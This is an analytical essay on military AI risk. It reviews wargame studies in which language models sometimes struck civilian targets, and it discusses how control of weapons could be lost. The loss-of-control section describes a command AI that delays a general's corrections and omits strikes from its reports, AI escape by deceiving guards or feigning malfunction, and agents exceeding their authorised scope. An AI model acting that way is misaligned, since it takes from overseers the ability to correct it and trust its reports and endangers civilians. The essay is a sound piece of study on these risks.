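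In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted their published code to study which targets the models chose. He ran 30 simulations each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, the same model played all six unnamed countries in an air conflict. He set ten of each model's simulations in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and kept the rest of the scenario the same.

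Each simulation lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30 and had to write down its reasons. Another prompted model then summarised what had happened and sent the summary to all six countries before the next turn.

Half of the 30 actions were military strikes, with five targets of each type:

- **Military:** for example, an airbase or a command bunker.
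- **Dual-use:** infrastructure that serves both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station or a railway station.
- **Civilian:** a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital or a residential city.

Drinkall treated any strike on the civilian list as crossing a "red line" because it appears to break the rule of distinction in the laws of war. He called dual-use strikes a "grey zone" because some of them may be lawful.

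He also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties by averaging the casualties from three real attacks in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a database of political violence. The figures ranged from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
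| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The casualty figures cover only civilian and dual-use strikes.

### Reading the results

LLaMA-3.1 was the most dangerous of the three models on every measure in the table, but 30 simulations per model is a small sample. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1's simulations were significantly more likely than those of either other model to include at least one civilian strike. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 did not differ significantly on either measure, and none of the models differed significantly in dual-use strikes.

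Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. His results support this for LLaMA-3.1 but are too uncertain to rank the other two models.

The models differed mainly in how often they made a first attack on civilians. Multiplied by 30 simulations, the averages come to about 104 civilian strikes for LLaMA-3.1, 45 for GPT-4o and 27 for Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1 made its strikes in 20 simulations, GPT-4o in about ten and Gemini-2.5 in five, so each model averaged about five strikes in the simulations where it attacked civilians at all. One possible reason for the repeated strikes is that all six countries ran on the same model and read the same summary, so one attack on civilians may have provoked others or made them seem normal.

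If every country used all its actions, a simulation would contain 252 of them, and players who chose at random would attack civilians about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 did so fewer than four times, so the models clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time. This is not very reassuring, because a military staff should never pick a refugee camp from a list of targets, however long the war lasts.

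Expected casualties per strike rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A few choices can change this average a lot, since one strike on a hospital adds as many expected casualties as 21 strikes on power stations. Civilian strikes also became more frequent in the later turns.

The experiment cannot show why. The countries may have been retaliating for earlier attacks, as human governments do. The models may also have become less consistent as the exchange grew longer, a weakness that other researchers have found in tests unrelated to war. A commander could change a strategy of retaliation with different instructions, but inconsistency would be a reason to keep a model out of any long operation.

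The region made little difference to civilian strikes. GPT-4o chose similar numbers of dual-use targets in every region, after Drinkall corrected for the number of comparisons. Gemini-2.5 chose significantly more in the Middle East and Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea, and LLaMA-3.1 chose more in Eastern Europe. Drinkall looked for regional bias because a model more likely to bomb one part of the world than another would be a serious problem for any military planner. He says that finding such effects reliably would take many more simulations.

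### Objections to the simulations

#### The prompts

Drinkall accepts that the set-up probably strongly influenced the results. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. He wants further tests with different prompts and lists of actions. He presents his work mainly as a way to compare models, and says it does not predict what they would do in a real war.

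Another difficulty is that the list labelled hospitals as hospitals. The experiment therefore measured whether the model was willing to attack one, but not whether it could recognise one that an intelligence report had wrongly described as an ammunition store. Real accidents may often involve mistaken identity, so a model with a perfect score in these simulations could still cause them.

The scoring could be too harsh on some strikes and too lenient on others. A commercial airport that military aircraft also use can be a lawful target, so some of the "civilian" strikes might be defensible. Drinkall also gave military targets no casualty figure, although bombing a weapons factory in a crowded city could kill many civilians and might therefore be unlawful.

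#### Simulated stakes

A model may treat a simulation as a game because nobody dies in it, and the same objection applies to simulations with people. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery, who studies wargaming, that highly abstract computer-assisted games encourage escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons, because they hide human suffering. If Emery is right, some of the violence in simulations with language models may come from the format rather than the models.

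A comparison with human players in the same scenario would help to separate the two. Drinkall's study did not include one, but he recommends it for future work. Three models sometimes attacked civilians in his study, but without that comparison it is unclear whether military officers given the same list would have done better.

#### Models that armed forces do not use

All three models are now out of date, and none was built for military use. Drinkall chose them because their developers had Pentagon contracts. He argues that harmful tendencies are hard to train out of a model, so some could survive in a military version.

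That is plausible, but extra training on the laws of war might make a model more careful, while training it to refuse less often, as the Pentagon reportedly asked of OpenAI, might make it easier to misuse. LLaMA-3.1 is especially relevant because the contractor Scale AI had already adapted a related model, Meta's Llama 3, into Defense Llama, which suggests courses of action to military planners. The study did not test Claude or Grok, both of which the military has used in the Maven targeting system.

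#### No chain of command

In the simulations, a strike took effect as soon as the model chose it. The Pentagon's plans for language models generally keep people between a model's output and any action. Thunderforge, a project that Scale AI leads with Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril, uses models to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games. It includes human oversight.

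American practice suggests what that oversight might catch. In Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with 35 expected civilian casualties reportedly needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense. Drinkall estimates more than 35 casualties for every civilian target on his list and fewer for every dual-use target. Under such a rule, senior officials would have reviewed all the red-line strikes but not the roughly 15 to 17 dual-use strikes in each simulation, whose lawfulness depends on careful judgement of each case. A casualty threshold also protects civilians only if the casualty estimate is right, and the estimate is harder to check if it comes from the same model that suggests the target.

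Drinkall replies that officers may rely most on a model when information is poor and time is short, and may then accept its suggestions uncritically. His simulations included no officers, so they cannot test this.

### Other tests of law and judgement

A simpler test is to give a model an unlawful order and see whether it refuses. Mavi and others did this in 2025 and treated refusals as a sign that a model follows the law. Drinkall considers such tests helpful but possibly insufficient, because wars contain many decisions that are neither obviously lawful nor obviously criminal. A model might also refuse a direct order to bomb a hospital but choose to bomb one by itself ten turns into a simulated war. The opposite could happen too, so neither test can replace the other.

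Scale AI has published a larger set of single questions, based on 400 diplomatic crises written by experts. It measures whether a model favours escalation, cooperation, support for allies or humanitarian intervention. These questions do not have correct answers in the way that one about bombing a hospital does, but a government might still want to know if its model leans towards escalation. Scale AI also sells military planning software that runs on such models, so Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about companies that help to judge their own products applies here too.

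Goecks and Waytowich's COA-GPT (2024) is closer to capability research. They tested how quickly a language model could produce plans for a simulated operation, how well the plans fitted military doctrine and how well the model responded to a commander's comments. A fast plan that follows doctrine may still be bad, and a commander who gets a plan in seconds may feel pressure to approve it quickly.

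### Weapons in service and long wars

Published research now covers several questions that were missing from it in 2021. Salmon's team looked for hazards in the design of an AGI weapon, Rivera and others measured escalation, and Drinkall and Mavi tested whether models follow the laws of war. These studies examined either an imaginary AGI or an ordinary language model in a text-based game.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that a growing number of weapons already in service contain AI, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, and platforms that coordinate forces on the battlefield. Existing rules, like the Pentagon's definition, do not distinguish autonomous weapons that use modern AI from older ones, so the paper proposes a new definition based on how a weapon behaves. It also calls for AI researchers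 to take part at every stage of regulation.

None of the experiments followed a model through months of use by the same staff, when enfeeblement would be most likely to appear. Fourteen turns are too few to show whether officers could stop checking suggestions that had usually been right, how an enemy could learn to deceive the system, or what could happen if the developer replaced the model with one that behaves differently.

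A more informative experiment would give the same targeting problems to two groups of officers, one with a language model and one without. Researchers would include some unlawful suggestions among the model's answers and count how many the officers caught, first when new to the system and again after several months. That would test the assumption behind current American policy, which is that a person who makes the final decision will notice when the machine is wrong.

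## How could control of weapons be lost, and how bad could it be?

People could lose control of weapons even if no AGI seized them. Automated forces on two sides could escalate a crisis too fast for anyone to intervene, or officers could get into the habit of approving whatever a machine suggests. The harm would depend mainly on the type of weapon. Autonomous drones alone probably could not kill a million people in the near future, but a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions.

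### Is the danger obvious?

McLean and colleagues wrote of the "obvious catastrophic risks" of losing control of autonomous weapons to an AGI, but gave no argument or source for the claim.

Calling the risk large is a claim about both severity and likelihood. Severity varies widely. An AGI that took over one warship's missile defences might shoot down an airliner, which would be a disaster but not a global catastrophe. Likelihood depends on a chain of events, any of which might not happen. Anyone who makes this claim therefore has to say which weapons the AGI would control and how it would get them.

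### Four ways to lose control

#### A general system in command pursues the wrong goal

Suppose a military connects a general-purpose AI to its command and control (the people, procedures and systems that direct its forces). Staff tell the AI to reduce the number of missiles the enemy launches. The AI calculates that the quickest way is to bomb launchers parked beside a hospital. It sends the order through the usual channel, so the crews obey. A general notices and changes the instructions. If training has led the AI to treat corrections as obstacles to its goal, it may delay the general's message or leave later strikes out of its reports, and the general has then lost control of the weapons.

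The early steps in this sequence are plausible. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) point out in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that existing machine-learning systems often reach their stated targets in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. For an accident to become a loss of control, the AI would have to resist correction, and there is no public evidence of a military system doing so. The sequence would also stop if a person properly reviewed each order before it reached a crew.

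#### A system outside the military gains access to weapons

In the scenario McLean and colleagues seem to have had in mind, a company develops an AI that is very good at finding flaws in software. The AI escapes its test environment, breaks into a defence supplier's computers and moves from there into a military network. It works out how to send commands that weapons will accept, and the network's defenders fail to remove it in time.

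Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, list several ways an AI might escape confinement, all suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very intelligent AI might persuade or trick its guards, use a channel to the outside world that its designers had overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that someone switches off the restrictions. Better software security would not stop an AI that persuaded or tricked people into releasing it.

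An intruder could also start a war without controlling any weapons. Maas and colleagues describe "catalytic escalation", in which a third party starts a war between two countries by attacking the command systems of one that has nuclear weapons. An AI could be the third party. They add that nuclear forces depend on electricity grids and ordinary computer systems, which may be easier to reach than the weapons. If an AI blacked out an early-warning station during a crisis, the country that owned it might be wrong about who had attacked it, even though it still controlled all its missiles.

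#### Automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene

In one scenario, two rival states each let software respond to certain attacks, because the slower side would lose. One side's software mistakes a malfunction for an attack and responds with a real one, so the other side's software responds in turn. The exchange may go through several rounds before officers on either side understand how it began. Apart from the first mistake, each system may work as its designers intended.

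American and Chinese security experts discussed a version of this in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to step in. He proposed a military hotline for incidents involving AI, though a hotline would help only if there were enough time to call. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, noted that a country under attack might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered it or lost control of a machine.

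The best-known historical case is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because ground radar had not confirmed the launches and he judged that a real attack would involve many more missiles. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

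Petrov's decision shows that an automated system can issue a high-confidence warning that is wrong, and that a sceptical person with a few minutes to think can catch the error. The world might not have ended without him, because his job was to pass on warnings and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often people catch such errors.

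The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a retaliation system that could launch the country's nuclear arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. According to Maas and colleagues, Perimeter still included a few human operators and was meant to be switched on only during a crisis.

#### Operators keep their authority but stop using their judgement

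Suppose a targeting system gives good advice for months, so its operators check it less carefully. Commanders see that approvals are quick and schedule more strikes, which leaves less time for each check. Experienced staff leave, and their replacements have never chosen a target without the system. When the system recommends striking a school, an officer approves it. This is a borderline case of losing control, because the operators can still stop any strike but no longer know which ones to stop.

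Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

Two shootdowns by American Patriot air-defence batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are real examples of misplaced reliance on automation. One battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. In the Tornado case, the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry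 also found other causes, including a probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal and gaps in the battery's communications.

The shootdowns show that a human decision is a weak safeguard when the machine supplies nearly all the information and the crew has almost no time. They are poor evidence about whether an AGI could take over a command system or break into one, because they were accidents involving narrow software that followed fixed rules and had no goal of its own to protect, and the crews never lost the ability to hold their fire. The shootdowns alone also don't give an error rate, which would require a count of the times when crews were right to overrule or trust the machine.

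### Barrett and Baum's six conditions

Barrett and Baum organised their model as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear power stations. At the top of this tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI, which can happen only if all six of these conditions hold:

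1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a "seed AI" capable of starting that process.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
4. People try to make the AI's goals safe and fail, or do not try.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

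If C1 to C6 stand for the conditions, the probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × P(C3 | C1, C2) × … × P(C6 | C1, …, C5)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the third term is the chance that containment fails, given that superintelligence is possible and someone has built the seed AI. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of them highly uncertain.

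#### What a weapons link could change

Some of the failures Barrett and Baum list seem more likely in a military project, though they did not model military projects separately. They say developers might leave out containment because they want their AI to gain a decisive advantage. That aim would be more natural for a country in an arms race than for a software company. They also warn that an adversary might interfere with an AI's goals, and that boards set up to review risky research could overlook secret projects.

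The table uses invented numbers to show how such changes combine. The first two conditions are taken to hold already, and the fourth and fifth are grouped as "unsafe goals". Each probability is conditional on the failures above it.

| Failure | Without a weapons link | With a weapons link |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The AI has unsafe goals | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Deterrence fails | 0.5 | 0.7 |
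| All three (product) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The risk more than doubles, although no single probability rises by more than 0.2. If there were only a one in ten chance that the first two conditions held, the totals would fall to 0.006 and 0.014, but their ratio would stay the same.

The result depends on the invented figures. Armed forces have experience guarding secrets, so a military project might contain its AI better than a company would. If the chance of containment failure fell to 0.2 and the other two figures in the right-hand column stayed the same, the product would be 0.07, only slightly more than without the weapons link. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive advantage. If he is right, the probability that deterrence fails is 1 in both columns, and the weapons link raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.20.

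The word "given" in the formula matters because failures often share a cause. In a hypothetical example, half of all projects are rushed and half are careful. Containment fails in 50% of rushed projects and 10% of careful ones, while goals are unsafe in 70% and 10% respectively. The averages are 0.3 and 0.4, as in the table, and their product is 0.12. But both failures occur in 35% of rushed projects and 1% of careful ones, which averages 0.18. A project that has failed at containment was probably rushed, so its chance of unsafe goals is 0.6 rather than 0.4. Military competition would be an obvious reason to rush, so an analyst who multiplied the simple averages would probably underestimate the risk.

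#### What the model leaves out

The six conditions describe a superintelligence that takes power. They fit an AI that breaks into military systems and, in extreme cases, one that a military has put in command. Automated escalation and careless approval can happen without superintelligence, escape or hostile goals, so those dangers are additional to the formula's total.

An event tree might work better for escalation. It starts from one event, such as a false alarm, and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both methods and says that much of the existing analysis of catastrophic AI risk is difficult to use directly for practical decisions, such as which safeguards to put first or how much risk to accept. The invented numbers above have the same weakness. They show how a weapons link could matter, but a government could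 not use them to decide whether to forbid one.

### How much harm each type of weapon could do

#### Drones

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They conclude that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause one in the near term.

Cost is not the main obstacle to a mass-casualty drone attack. Anthony Aguirre estimated that an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, assuming that a small killer drone could cost $100, that half of the drones would fail, and that delivering them would double the price. On the same assumptions, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, about the price of eight American Minuteman III nuclear missiles with their warheads.

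Maas and colleagues put more weight on production. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The war in Ukraine has made that figure obsolete, since Ukraine alone now reports making well over a million small drones a year. Most of these need a pilot and have a short range, so delivery is now a better reason for doubt than production. An attacker would have to bring millions of drones close to their victims in several parts of the world without anyone stopping the preparations.

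A smaller attack could still be terrible. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, whom Maas and colleagues quote, thinks that a swarm could cause as much destruction as the bombing of Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Maas and colleagues also list cases that need more research, including drones that spread chemical or biological agents and governments that use autonomous weapons for genocide. If drones spread such agents, the agents would do most of the killing, so the number of drones would be a poor measure of the danger.

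#### Conventional forces

Aircraft, artillery and non-nuclear missiles have already killed many millions of people. The Second World War killed tens of millions, the great majority without nuclear weapons, but it took six years and huge numbers of people to make, move and load the weapons. An AI that seized a modern air force would soon need people to refuel and rearm the aircraft, and they could refuse. The greater danger may be that an AI starts a war which people then choose to continue.

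#### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons would not require such a long effort. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people, and many later weapons are far more powerful. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone.

Smoke from burning cities could kill more people than the explosions. In one scenario that Maas and colleagues describe, 100 nuclear bombs on cities and industrial areas would reduce American and Chinese harvests of maize and wheat by about 20–40% for five years. That could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models, and not everyone at risk would necessarily die. Even so, a nuclear war could pass the threshold of a million deaths without any climate effect.

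The severity of losing control of a nuclear arsenal can therefore fairly be called "obvious". It is not obvious how severe losing control of a fleet of armed drones would be, or how likely either loss of control is.

### What experts expect

In the expert survey mentioned earlier, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (*How long until human-level AI?*, 2011) questioned 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. Each estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass as human in conversation came from the US military, a private company or an open-source project.

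The answers "diverged wildly", according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Four experts put the chance above 60% no matter who built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, and the rest disagreed about which developer was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI and others about the people who would control it. A military might be better than an open-source project at containing an AGI but also more likely to misuse it, so the experts may have disagreed partly because they were worried about different risks.

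The survey is too small and too old to settle much. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that attendees of an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. The question was also about who builds the AGI, and did not specify whether it would have weapons.

More recent forecasts come from a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, put it at 70%, and the general public at 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The threshold is low enough that an automated air-defence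 system shooting down one full airliner would meet it.

The institute also asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate of the probability by 2100 was 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly. These estimates cover every way AI might cause so many deaths, and the institute did not report how much of the risk comes from weapons.

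### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues found few signs in 2023 that any state wanted to automate nuclear launches. Senior American defence officials had said that a human would always be in the loop. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Nuclear-armed states have resisted a wider commitment. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the first resolution of its kind. It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Every other nuclear-armed state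 abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

A government can vote against the resolution without wanting AI to launch its missiles. Mennesson and Harjani were unsurprised by the result, which they connect with long-standing concerns about regulating the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime", though the delegation was discussing a companion resolution on military AI in general. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in any case.

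Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

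A government could keep these promises and still have AI filter the satellite data, assess the threat and draft the options, leaving a person to make the final decision. Petrov could doubt his warning because he knew the satellites were unreliable and could see that the radar had not confirmed it. An officer who received one fluent summary of all the evidence might not see such reasons for doubt. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of automation.

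### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can argue that an AGI able to seize weapons would not need them. An AI that could break into a well-defended military network could presumably also steal money, shut down power grids or manipulate politicians. On this argument, keeping AI away from weapons would barely reduce the risk, because containment would already have failed.

This argument is persuasive for a superintelligence but less so for a weaker system. An AI that could never break into a missile base might still do great harm if its owners had connected it to missiles. Connections to weapons therefore matter most for AI of moderate ability, which includes any system that armed forces could deploy soon.

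Another reason for scepticism is that militaries isolate their most dangerous systems. Nuclear forces use dedicated communications, and a launch normally requires several people to act, so an AI on the public internet cannot simply send a missile an order. But isolation depends on people configuring it correctly. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope and reached other organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents are evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and that supposedly closed test environments can fail to contain them, but not that an agent could take over a weapon, since military networks have different defences and a weapon needs more than network access to fire. Isolation from the internet also does not protect against a model that the military has installed on its own classified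 network, though being on that network does not in itself connect the model to a launcher.

The last objection is that the weapons in service are narrow. A ship's defensive gun can shoot only at what comes within range, and its software cannot make plans or take control of other weapons, so a successful intruder would gain only one gun. But a command system that assigns targets to many weapons could cause much more harm. General-purpose models already help people assign targets, so the danger depends heavily on which orders the command software can send without a person's approval.
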